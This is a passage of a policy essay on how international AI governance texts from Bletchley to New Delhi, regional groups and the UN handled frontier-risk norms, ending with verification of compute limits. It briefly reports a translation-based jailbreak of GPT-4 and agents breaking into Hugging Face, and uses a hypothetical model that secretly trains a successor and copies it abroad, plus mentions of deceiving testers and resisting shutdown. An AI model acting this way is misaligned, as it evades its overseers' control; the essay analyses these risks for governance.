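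The larger break from safety came at the Paris summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reports that the Paris statement had 61 signatories, including China and India, and describes its aim as "safe, ethical, open, and inclusive" AI, which made safety one goal among several. The United States and Britain did not sign, and Britain complained that the text did too little on national security. India had some influence on this change because it co-chaired the summit, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* notes.

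The safety institutes changed their names too. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. By December 2025 the international network had also removed "safety" from its name, according to MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. But the network's members still planned to develop ways of testing advanced AI, according to a statement that month from DSIT, the British technology ministry. The name changes are therefore weak evidence that the work has stopped, and it is better to look at what governments promised.

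### People, planet and progress

India organised its summit around three *sutras* (guiding principles), called People, Planet and Progress. The first two echo the title of the Paris statement on AI "for People and the Planet". Seven working groups sat under the *sutras* and covered skills, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and social good. The groups were called *chakras*, which IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, describes in a background note as centres of energy and action. India chaired each group with foreign co-chairs, and more than 100 countries took part, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

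Safety was therefore one of seven themes, and the organisers' background note, unusually, treats it mainly as a problem of unequal access to tools. Poorer countries lack software for testing models before deployment, auditing algorithms, detecting bias and making a model forget data. The organisers feared a "two-tiered" system in which only technologically advanced regions could oversee AI properly. They proposed sharing these tools instead of relying only on regulation, which they thought might stifle innovation.

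India's approach is a clear case of what Acharya calls grafting, because it attached the testing standard from Bletchley to the older complaint that technology is concentrated in a few countries. The complaint is reasonable, since a health ministry that buys a foreign chatbot can't judge the product without some way to test it. But the testing tools would mostly help governments check how AI behaves in use, without giving them a say over what a laboratory in California or Beijing trains.

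### What the governments endorsed

The AI Impact Summit Declaration (2026) is mostly a list of voluntary projects:

- a charter on wider access to computing power, data and other basic AI resources;
- a Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another;
- a Trusted AI Commons, which collects testing tools, benchmarks and good practice;
- a network of institutions that use AI in science;
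- a platform for sharing knowledge about AI and social empowerment;
- guidance on retraining workers and on energy-efficient AI.

The New Delhi Declaration has no legal force. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and in six places the governments "take note" of a project, a phrase that the UN General Assembly has defined as neither approval nor disapproval. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a $200 billion boost for India alongside it.

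China, the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the text. The list published by India's embassy in Belgrade has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Other counts go as high as 91.

The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration, while "access" appears seven times. The theme of the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" became a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, already contains the final wording of that section, so leaders did not remove safety at the last minute. It is unclear who asked for "secure". Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their institutes' names, so India may have chosen a word that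 they would accept.

Counting provisions gives a fairer comparison than counting words. The table shows which of four elements of the frontier norm appear in each summit's main texts. For Seoul, it combines the ministers' statement with the companies' commitments.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models treated as a separate class | Yes | Yes | No | No |
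| Catastrophic dangers named | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Developers expected to test for them | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Work on shared thresholds | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Elements present** | **3** | **4** | **0** | **0** |
| China endorsed the governments' text | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States endorsed it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The drop from four to zero happened in Paris, a year before New Delhi. The Paris statement still praised the safety work of the first two summits and promised to address AI's risks to reliable information, but the New Delhi statement did neither.

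The United States signed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the endorsement noteworthy for this reason, and also reports that the American government rejected global governance of AI. Washington could do both because the New Delhi text doesn't govern anything. The declaration probably requires very little of its signatories, since Washington, Beijing, Moscow and Kyiv could all sign it in the same week.

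### India's choices at home

The summit closely followed India's domestic policy. In November 2025 the electronics ministry published guidelines from a committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras. In *India AI Governance Guidelines*, Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on data, consumers and crime cover many of the risks. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that responsible innovation takes priority over caution, all else being equal.

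Their general approach is to regulate uses of AI through each sector's authorities, such as the central bank for finance, and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". This conflicts directly with the core of the frontier norm, which applies to the models themselves.

The committee did, however, include loss of control among the six categories of risk in its guidelines, and it warned that advanced systems might develop covert ways of communicating and act together. It recommended human approval at critical points, audit trails, regular testing, and circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to supervise, as in automated share trading. These measures mostly apply to organisations that use AI in India. That makes sense for a government with no power over the foreign laboratories that train most frontier models, but the measures do not address what those laboratories do.

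A deeper difference is that the committee wanted an Indian risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", supported by a national database of AI incidents. It told regulators to give priority to "real and present harm". One of its examples is software that reads medical scans, which people could misuse to learn the sex of a foetus and abort girls. A framework written in London or San Francisco would probably have omitted this risk. The method's weakness is that a model able to help make a biological weapon produces no incidents until someone uses it for that purpose. The committee partly allowed for this by recommending forecasting exercises and, in the long term, new laws for emerging capabilities.

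India's AI Safety Institute has a similar emphasis. The committee wanted it to test systems, draft standards, advise regulators and promote tools for reducing bias and explaining a model's decisions. None of the functions it listed specifically concerns dangerous capabilities. The institute was also barely running. The committee called it "recently established", yet three months later the Press Information Bureau wrote that India "is establishing" it. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted before the summit that the institute was absent from the agenda.

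The government has been quicker to provide computing power. It offers researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 AI chips at less than 100 rupees an hour (roughly a dollar), which it says is under half the usual price. It also supports four start-ups building Indian models. Its language platform, BHASHINI, handles 36 languages in text and 22 in speech, and a government chatbot answers more than 20,000 questions a day from farmers in 11 regional languages.

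These priorities also suit India's place in the industry. Reema Bhattacharya of the consultancy Verisk Maplecroft told AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, that she did not expect India to become a centre of frontier AI soon and thought mass adoption was a more realistic path. Limits on frontier models would do India little harm today, but they could harm it considerably if they later made the best models harder to obtain, or if they applied to Indian developers just as they caught up.

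### Was a safety forum lost?

At an event that the campaign group AI Safety Connect held during the summit, its co-founder Cyrus Hodes complained that "the word safety keeps missing from the title" and feared that safety was missing from the agenda too (Lokmat Times, *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi*). The Atlantic Council objected to the summit's structure, arguing that safety should not be one of seven themes because all the others depend on it. If a model can deceive its testers, a government cannot rely on it in hospitals or schools.

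In the summits, critics like these had lost the only regular meetings at which ministers from the United States, China, India and Europe discussed frontier risk together. The network of safety institutes did not replace them, because neither China nor India was among its ten founding members. The work on shared risk thresholds also lost its forum. Ministers at Seoul had planned to develop proposals before the Paris summit, but the New Delhi declaration, issued 21 months after Seoul, does not mention the idea.

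The loss looks smaller by the end of 2026, because governments have begun to discuss these dangers elsewhere. In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with participants from more than 170 countries. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described the dialogue's central question as whether AI can benefit everyone safely and fairly. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argued that a roadmap for addressing the risks was "already in our hands". The Barbados summit followed in the autumn, as did the Finnish president's call for control of frontier models. But a two-day UN meeting on every aspect of AI cannot go into as much detail as the Seoul summit did, and none of these meetings has agreed on a threshold.

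Supporters of the change thought the old agenda was too narrow. Singh writes in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment essay collection, that India prioritized questions that the earlier, safety-oriented summits had not. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed a shift away from "theoretical hazards". That description has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the case for a broader agenda does not depend on the hazards being theoretical.

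The better argument for the wider agenda is that it gives more governments a reason to take part. A government that has no frontier laboratory, too few computers and no good AI in its own languages gains little from a meeting about models it cannot build. It may attend, and later help enforce limits, if the meeting also offers something it needs. Endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, which seems to support this, but Britain had deliberately invited a small group, so much of the growth may reflect a longer guest list. The African share of countries rose only from about 11% at Bletchley (three of 28) to 14% at New Delhi (12 of 87).

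Defenders also argue, correctly, that present harms are safety problems. India takes deepfakes, discrimination and harm to children seriously in its domestic guidelines, but the declaration it persuaded other countries to sign contains nothing about deepfakes, bias, fraud, privacy or children. The only drawback of AI that governments openly acknowledge in the declaration is the demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources. The argument therefore supports India's domestic policy but hardly the declaration, which also leaves out future dangers.

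The inclusion and frontier safety agendas are compatible. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to comply with most of a set of harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu, which its safety training had covered poorly. Testing frontier models in Hindi, Tamil or Swahili would serve both agendas, and India is unusually well placed to lead this work. The Trusted AI Commons could host such tests if its members chose to build them.

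### Dropped without an argument

India's two main texts come out differently under the four questions for classifying a state's version of a norm.

| | New Delhi declaration | Domestic guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Trust, security, voluntary company measures | Human oversight, testing, loss of control as a risk |
| Cut | Frontier models as a class, catastrophic harm, developers' special responsibility | Frontier models as a class |
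| Added | Access, skills, science, energy, respect for sovereignty | Evidence of harm in India, cheap computing power, legal rules built into software |
| Is anyone obliged to act? | No | Under existing laws, but the new measures are mostly voluntary |
| Outcome | Rejection by omission | Localization of AI safety in general, without the core of the frontier norm |

The declaration is polite, but it counts as "rejection" because it doesn't keep the norm's wording, which even rhetorical adoption would require. This classification applies to every signatory, including Britain, which launched the norm, and the United States. It doesn't mean that India opposes the norm. India endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and has not withdrawn from either.

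The New Delhi summit's declaration left out special limits on frontier models without anyone having to argue against them, so it contains neither validity contestation nor applicatory contestation. The omission is easier to reverse than an open rejection, since a later host can restore the subject without any government having to back down. It also left supporters of limits with no stated objection to answer. In the official outcomes described by The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the word "frontier" appears only in the title of a separate set of commitments by companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

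### The next host

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. It estimates the cost at about six million francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

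La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland also intends to stress the involvement of developing countries, which would continue India's focus on participation. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo (2026), so governments outside the West will continue to help set the agenda.

Some Swiss politicians want the summit to produce more than another declaration. In *Parldigi direkt*, a column by a member of the Swiss parliament, Andrey (2026) warns that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo. The organisers have left their framework open to new developments, so they could still add frontier risk before June. So far they have brought back the word "safe" but applied it to the *use* of AI. Under that wording, delegates could spend two days discussing how a hospital should use a model without asking whether its developer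 should have trained or released it.

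## Regional versions in Southeast Asia, Africa, the BRICS and the Gulf

India could change the agenda by hosting a summit. Most developing countries have to work through groups, and several groups wrote their own AI texts in 2024 and 2025. ASEAN adopted a guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and expanded it in January 2025. The African Union adopted a continental strategy in July 2024. The BRICS group, which began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and later admitted South Africa and others, issued a leaders' statement on AI in July 2025. In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) published a national AI charter in 2024.

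| | ASEAN guide | African Union strategy | BRICS statement | UAE charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from the frontier norm | Testing, incident reporting, alignment research | A general aim of reducing risk | Human oversight, attention to "long-term risks" | Human oversight, safety |
| Cut | Compulsory duties, thresholds | Frontier models as a class, thresholds | Developers' duty to test for catastrophic dangers, thresholds | Frontier models as a class, thresholds |
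| Added | Advice for a region that mostly uses foreign AI | African development goals and culture | Sovereignty, a right to develop AI, open source | Technological excellence, "peaceful coexistence" with AI |
| Legally binding? | No | No | No | No |

The three groups include 71 of the UN's 193 members, counting the UAE as one of the BRICS. They leave out most of Latin America, Central Asia, the Pacific and the Arab states of Asia. Groups that decide by consensus tend to publish what their least willing member will accept, so some members' national rules can be stricter than the group's texts. South Korea belongs to none of the three. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places separate safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. These duties are closer to the frontier norm than anything in the table.

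### Singapore's part in the ASEAN guide

In 2023 European officials lobbied Asian governments to adopt rules like the EU's. ASEAN instead chose voluntary guidance. Its secretary-general, Kao (2025), described this guidance in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit* as a "baseline standard" that balances economic benefits against risks.

The first edition listed six risks of generative AI, including factual errors, deepfakes and bias. The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* reports that the 2025 edition added "frontier and systemic risks", although the technology was not yet widespread in the region. A year later, governments meeting in New Delhi left frontier risk out of their declaration.

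Much of the expanded guide appears to come from one member, Singapore. ASEAN (2025) arranged its recommendations under nine headings, and the last four are security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for public good. Singapore had used the same four headings in the same order in its framework for generative AI, published in May 2024.

Singapore's government is also one of the few outside the West that promote research on controlling frontier models. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities covers research on assessing a system's risks, building it to be trustworthy, and keeping control of it after deployment. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang helped plan the meeting, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Consensus argues that even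 rivals could gain from sharing some of this work, as competing aircraft makers do from sharing safety information.

The Consensus lists research problems and does not limit any model. Singapore's guidance for AI developers is also mostly voluntary, so the country has kept the frontier class and the testing standard without adopting a prohibition. As a small trading state, Singapore has good reasons to host meetings between American and Chinese scientists, and it has few frontier developers of its own to restrict. But other countries without frontier laboratories have dropped the subject while Singapore has not, so the lack of a laboratory cannot fully explain why they did.

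ASEAN's leaders have since followed the guide with an institution, the AI Safety Network. In their October 2025 declaration on the network, ASEAN (2025) named a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks. According to Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem*, the network will support ASEAN's digital officials, build expertise and promote safety research once it is operational. Like the ASEAN Regional Forum of the 1990s, it gives members a permanent place to cooperate but has no inspectors.

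### Africa's complaint of neglect

The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) links AI to Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term development plan, and to a "cultural renaissance". An OECD database entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), lists five aims for 2025–2030: to maximise benefits, build capabilities, minimise risks, stimulate investment and foster cooperation. Safety therefore competes with four other aims, as it did with six other themes in New Delhi.

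On its website, the African Union calls this approach "Africa-centric" and "development-focused". The order of priorities is reasonable for countries that train few large models and whose citizens often use foreign AI products that work badly in their languages. The weakness of this approach is that a dangerous model released in California or Hangzhou would also reach Africa, where hospitals and banks may have less money to protect themselves.

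The strategy guides national lawmakers but does not bind them. In *The African Union’s Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King’ori expect data protection laws to play a key role in regulating AI. The Malabo Convention, a binding African Union treaty on cyber security and personal data, came into force in 2023 for the minority of members that had ratified it. Under the convention, nobody may be subject to a decision with serious consequences that rests solely on automated processing. This rule requires some human control over such decisions, but it protects the person facing the decision, such as a loan applicant, and would not apply to a model that escapes from a laboratory.

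Some African governments have engaged with frontier risk individually. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Kenya was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes.

### The BRICS and AGI

The BRICS leaders asked for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at most mental work. They warned that a few actors might own it, which could increase inequality and "create new forms of technological dependence". They did not discuss the possibility that its owners might be unable to control it. They also wanted AGI research to help speed up economic growth.

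The leaders encouraged open-source development, which makes sense if the main danger is that a few companies own AGI, because governments should then spread the technology. But if the danger is the system itself, spreading it could make that danger greater. The leaders argued that openness lets researchers "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" safe systems, but no one can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

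The statement also calls for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" and for independent audits to detect bias. The leaders excluded military AI and left each country to address risks under its own policies.

Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China’s initiative* (2025) treats the BRICS statement as close to China's own initiative. Both support every country's right to develop AI, respect for sovereignty and a central role for the UN. But Brazil hosted the summit, and the leaders also asked for fair pay for copyright holders, protection for workers and limits on AI's use of energy and water. Brazil's Senate had approved a bill that included copyright payments seven months earlier. A fairer reading is that China and Brazil each got much of what they wanted, since their demands seldom conflicted.

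The BRICS leaders also insisted that governments must avoid duplicating global AI governance efforts "at all costs". A year later, China, Russia, Brazil and several other BRICS members founded WAICO. They may not have regarded it as duplication, or they may have come to accept some duplication.

At their next summit, in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, the leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities", according to *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). Xinhua's longer Chinese summary adds that they praised Shanghai's World AI Conference for its contribution to "AI for good". In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the Indian columnist MK (2026) complained that the declaration put no restraint on frontier development. The criticism is partly unfair, because Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown on the day the leaders adopted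 the declaration. But they had already had two months to consider the Hugging Face break-in.

One leader at the summit, South African President Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed something stricter. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reports that he wanted the BRICS to set up a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. He also asked for mandatory reporting of serious incidents, "progressively stronger safeguards as capability increases", and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity.

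Ramaphosa's proposal comes much closer to the frontier norm than the leaders' 2025 statement. It ties safeguards to what a model can do and would require someone to report failures. It also combines these demands with the claim to development, so that a country would not have to choose between safety and access. The proposal does not appear in Xinhua's summary of the declaration. China will chair the group in 2027, and if it took the proposal up seriously, it would have to let outsiders evaluate Chinese models.

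### A Gulf state with two sets of partners

The UAE's charter lists twelve short principles, including human oversight, privacy and reducing bias, and sets no penalties for breaking them. The frontier norm is more visible in the country's companies. G42, the Abu Dhabi developer that signed the Seoul commitments, has a safety framework with thresholds for how much its models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company wrote these thresholds itself and judges whether its models have reached them.

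The country's diplomacy is unusually broad. As a BRICS member, the country supported the 2025 statement on technological autonomy. Four days later, the head of its telecommunications regulator co-chaired a UN-backed AI meeting with France's AI envoy. In their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) report that participants came from around 170 countries.

But the UAE's largest data centres depend on American chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, under strict security and reporting conditions that bind G42 far more firmly than the charter does. The conditions are mainly meant to keep the chips from China, so they would do little to stop a model in Abu Dhabi from escaping its developers' control.

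### Bans that already exist

Governments in these groups prohibit some uses of AI at home. In February 2024, Brazil's top electoral court banned deepfakes in election campaigns. A candidate who uses one can lose the right to run or, if elected, lose office. That October, Singapore passed a law against realistic fakes of election candidates. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, forbids using AI for deliberate, systematic deception that causes serious harm.

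The bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 would prohibit social scoring by public authorities, predictions of crime based on someone's personality, AI that helps produce child abuse images, and autonomous weapons. Several of these bans resemble those in the EU's AI Act, but the ban on autonomous weapons goes beyond that Act, which does not cover military systems.

A general dislike of prohibitions therefore does not explain why the regional texts lack red lines. All of these bans concern what people do with AI. A court in Brasília can punish a Brazilian candidate, but it has much less power over an unreleased model in another country. To support a ban on dangerous capabilities, Brazil would have to trust American and Chinese authorities to enforce it or gain some right to check compliance.

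### One vote each at the UN

Laos has the same vote as the United States in the UN General Assembly. The 40 experts on the Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger and assess the evidence for it, but they are not supposed to tell governments to ban anything. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay opposed them. Weaker states could outvote the United States on who should study AI, but such a vote cannot force an American company to give the Panel access to a model.

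The Panel presented a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes it as the first meeting of UN members dedicated to AI governance.

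António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute for sustainable development. eTrade for all, a UN-led trade partnership, reported that panellists wanted human rights principles turned into "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines". Civil society groups were more specific. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists the bans they wanted in the official summary: biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal force, and AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Only the last could readily become a limit on a model's capabilities. The list resembles Brazil's bill more than it resembles the scientists' red lines from Beijing.

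Governments' common ground was less demanding. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the gaps in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include a ban on particular systems. According to G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, the American delegate, Katy Strickland, urged governments to adopt AI and to treat industry "as a full partner". That position leaves little room for limits that companies oppose.

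The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, informed by the Panel's next annual report. If the Panel's experts find good evidence that models are escaping control, governments without AI laboratories will be able to cite a report that neither the US nor the Chinese government wrote.

### Protection from one power or from both

Acharya's idea of norm subsidiarity, in which weaker states make rules to protect their autonomy, fits the African Union's strategy best. The strategy responds to neglect as much as to domination, and a government could use the data laws that support it against American or Chinese products.

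The BRICS statement offers protection mainly from Washington. Its warning about AGI "in the hands of a few actors" could also apply to Chinese companies, but Ethiopia would find it awkward to raise this in a group where China is the largest economy. The UAE, by contrast, has gained more freedom to act by joining both American and BRICS schemes, though its need for chips gives Washington the greater influence over it.

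ASEAN tries to preserve its independence by working with all sides. IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance* lists the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft and Google among the group's partners. At least four ASEAN members have also joined WAICO. Having many partners prevents any one of them from dictating the rules, but it may also discourage ASEAN from criticising them. The new safety network could protect its members better if it tested American and Chinese models by the same standard and published the failures of both.

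## What a single global red line would have to survive

To see how much adaptation a red line can take, it helps to apply the changes that governments have made elsewhere, one after another, to a single rule:

> No AI system may copy or improve itself without human authorization.

This red line is a simplified version of the first of those that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists a similar one. IDAIS extended the Beijing version to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so that building a successor under another name would not get around the ban. Here, "improve itself" also includes creating such systems.

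The rule has a weak point even before any government changes it. Developers already use AI to write code and train models, so a manager could approve a night of automated research with one click.

### One sentence, five changes

Suppose a company's model trains a stronger successor overnight and copies it to a rented server abroad, without approval for either step. The original rule forbids both. Each change in the versions below resembles one that a government has made or sought in a real text, though no government has proposed these versions.

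China, India and the BRICS have all left much to national law. A sovereignty clause would do the same:

> No AI system may copy or improve itself without human authorization, as each state defines it.

This still forbids anything the developer's own government has not authorized. But the government could give its laboratories a general licence for automated research, which would make the successor legal. If the licence also covered transfers, the copy would be legal too, even if the country hosting the server objected.

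Next comes a broad meaning of security:

> No AI system may threaten security by copying or improving itself without human authorization, as each state defines these terms.

A red line defined by threats to "security" would forbid only what a government regards as a threat. If "security" is read as broadly as the Chinese term *anquan*, officials could act against a model that copied itself to spread political rumours but ignore one that copied itself quietly. The US government could narrow the rule just as easily by deciding that its own military programmes protect security.

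An exemption for open models might rest on the argument that developers cannot control a model after publishing it:

> Apart from open-weight models, no AI system may threaten security by copying or improving itself without human authorization, as each state defines these terms.

Only closed models are still covered, and the company could escape the rule by publishing the weights first.

A cumulative definition, like the one in China's papers on autonomous weapons, turns the list of dangers into a list of conditions:

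> No AI system except an open-weight model may copy itself, improve itself, resist shutdown and threaten security, all without human authorization, as each state defines these terms.

A closed model now has to do all four things to break the rule. The model in the example would be legal as long as it shut down when told to.

Finally, a development exception adds a sentence:

> Nothing in this rule limits a state's right to research and develop AI.

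A negotiator could defend each of these changes as a modest concession, but together they leave a rule that forbids only a closed model that is already outside the laboratory and does all four things without any approval its government recognises. Most self-improvement happens in research, and no company plans to build such a model, so the rule would have little practical effect.

### Chemical weapons and the responsibility to protect

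The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has resisted this kind of narrowing because it defines chemical weapons as all toxic chemicals and their ingredients, unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. The treaty also lists specific chemicals, but the lists determine what states must declare and inspectors check, not what the treaty bans. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in Salisbury in 2018 was therefore already illegal as a weapon, although governments did not agree to add such agents to the lists until 2019.

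Pressure on the treaty has moved to the purposes it permits, which include law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. It took the treaty's members until 2021 to decide, by a vote, that law enforcement does not cover spraying such chemicals.

An AI treaty could copy this structure by banning all self-copying and self-improvement except for listed purposes and at a scale consistent with them, which would also cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. But the comparison fails on intention. A model may copy itself when nobody wanted it to, so an AI rule has to cover what a system does as well as what its makers intend. Armies had also largely lost interest in chemical weapons by the 1990s, whereas frontier AI companies are working to automate their own researchers' work, as Scher (2026) notes in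 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

The responsibility to protect shows how a state can accept a norm and keep control over its use. The text that China endorsed in 2005 required any collective use of force to go case by case through the Security Council, where China has a veto. In 2011, China abstained on a resolution that authorized force in Libya. After the intervention helped overthrow the Libyan government, China joined Russia in vetoing resolutions on Syria, without having to reject the norm itself.

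If the Security Council had to approve every response to a breach of an AI red line, the United States and China could each veto action against their own laboratories. The comparison with the responsibility to protect is limited, however, because that doctrine is mostly about what outsiders may do once a government has failed its people, while an AI red line would have to bind powerful states before any harm occurred. The Council also had weeks to debate Libya, whereas a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a model as large as Kimi K3 in about 21 minutes.

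### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that rivals may not cooperate, even against a grave threat, unless they can verify each other's compliance. Most proposals for doing this focus on the specialised chips that AI runs on, which are expensive and made in very few factories.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think inspectors could monitor known chips and track new ones from the factory, but that hidden chips become much harder to find as data centres shrink. A data centre equivalent to 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can spot. One equivalent to 1,000 uses cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and one equivalent to 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Even a facility equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 might escape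 notice if its owner is trying to hide it.

Four of the proposals set a limit on the computation in a single training run, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The choice matters a great deal for verification. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 1,000 of them reach the lowest limit in

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days, in a building that satellites would probably miss. Reaching 10²⁷ within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. A lenient limit is therefore easier to verify, but it allows more powerful models.

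Any fixed limit on training computation also weakens as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit could achieve what takes about 240 times as much computation today (3⁵ = 243). The paper therefore proposes restricting some AI research as well.

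Research is harder to monitor than large training runs. Scher lists 28 possible ways to monitor it, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, resident auditors and automated code review. But about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these methods for surveillance or political repression.

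On-site inspections are currently the most practical tool. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspections can often substitute for technical tools that are not ready. Still, governments may hesitate to use their inspection rights. The chemical weapons treaty allows short-notice "challenge" inspections at any facility, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

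Governments could also practise verification on export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes methods that include timing a chip's response to a trusted server to help establish where the chip is. The same tools could later monitor a safety agreement, though they would only detect violations, not stop them. Beijing might well refuse tools that Washington had first used against it, since in September 2026 it objected to bundling safety with chip controls.

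These chip checks can reveal a large training run, but copying finished weights takes hardly any computation, and none of the checks shows whether a human authorized a particular copy. To enforce the rule, inspectors would need laboratory records of who approved each new version and each transfer of weights, and a way to tell whether those records were complete.

### Four designs

Scher and colleagues have drafted the most ambitious design, a single treaty with identical limits for every country. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The United States and China would be the initial members of its executive council, and other countries would have much less power to change the limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet, so they suggest starting with transparency and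 confidence-building measures.

A smaller treaty could define only the prohibited act and leave the rest to national law. The Beijing scientists proposed a similar plan, with domestic rules checked by an international audit. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told the Seoul summit in 2024 that countries urgently needed consensus on red lines for risks the international community might find intolerable.

Parallel national rules would not need a common treaty. Zhang and colleagues see growing convergence on safety policies tied to dangerous capabilities, and they want China to require such policies. California and New York already require large developers to publish and follow them, and the EU's code of practice calls for similar ones. But the details differ. California requires developers to report imminent threats to life within 24 hours, while New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. China's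 assessments before release also check whether public AI services uphold "core socialist values". Passing in one country is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass in another. Governments would still have to add the mutual checks, perhaps by running the same self-copying test on each other's models.

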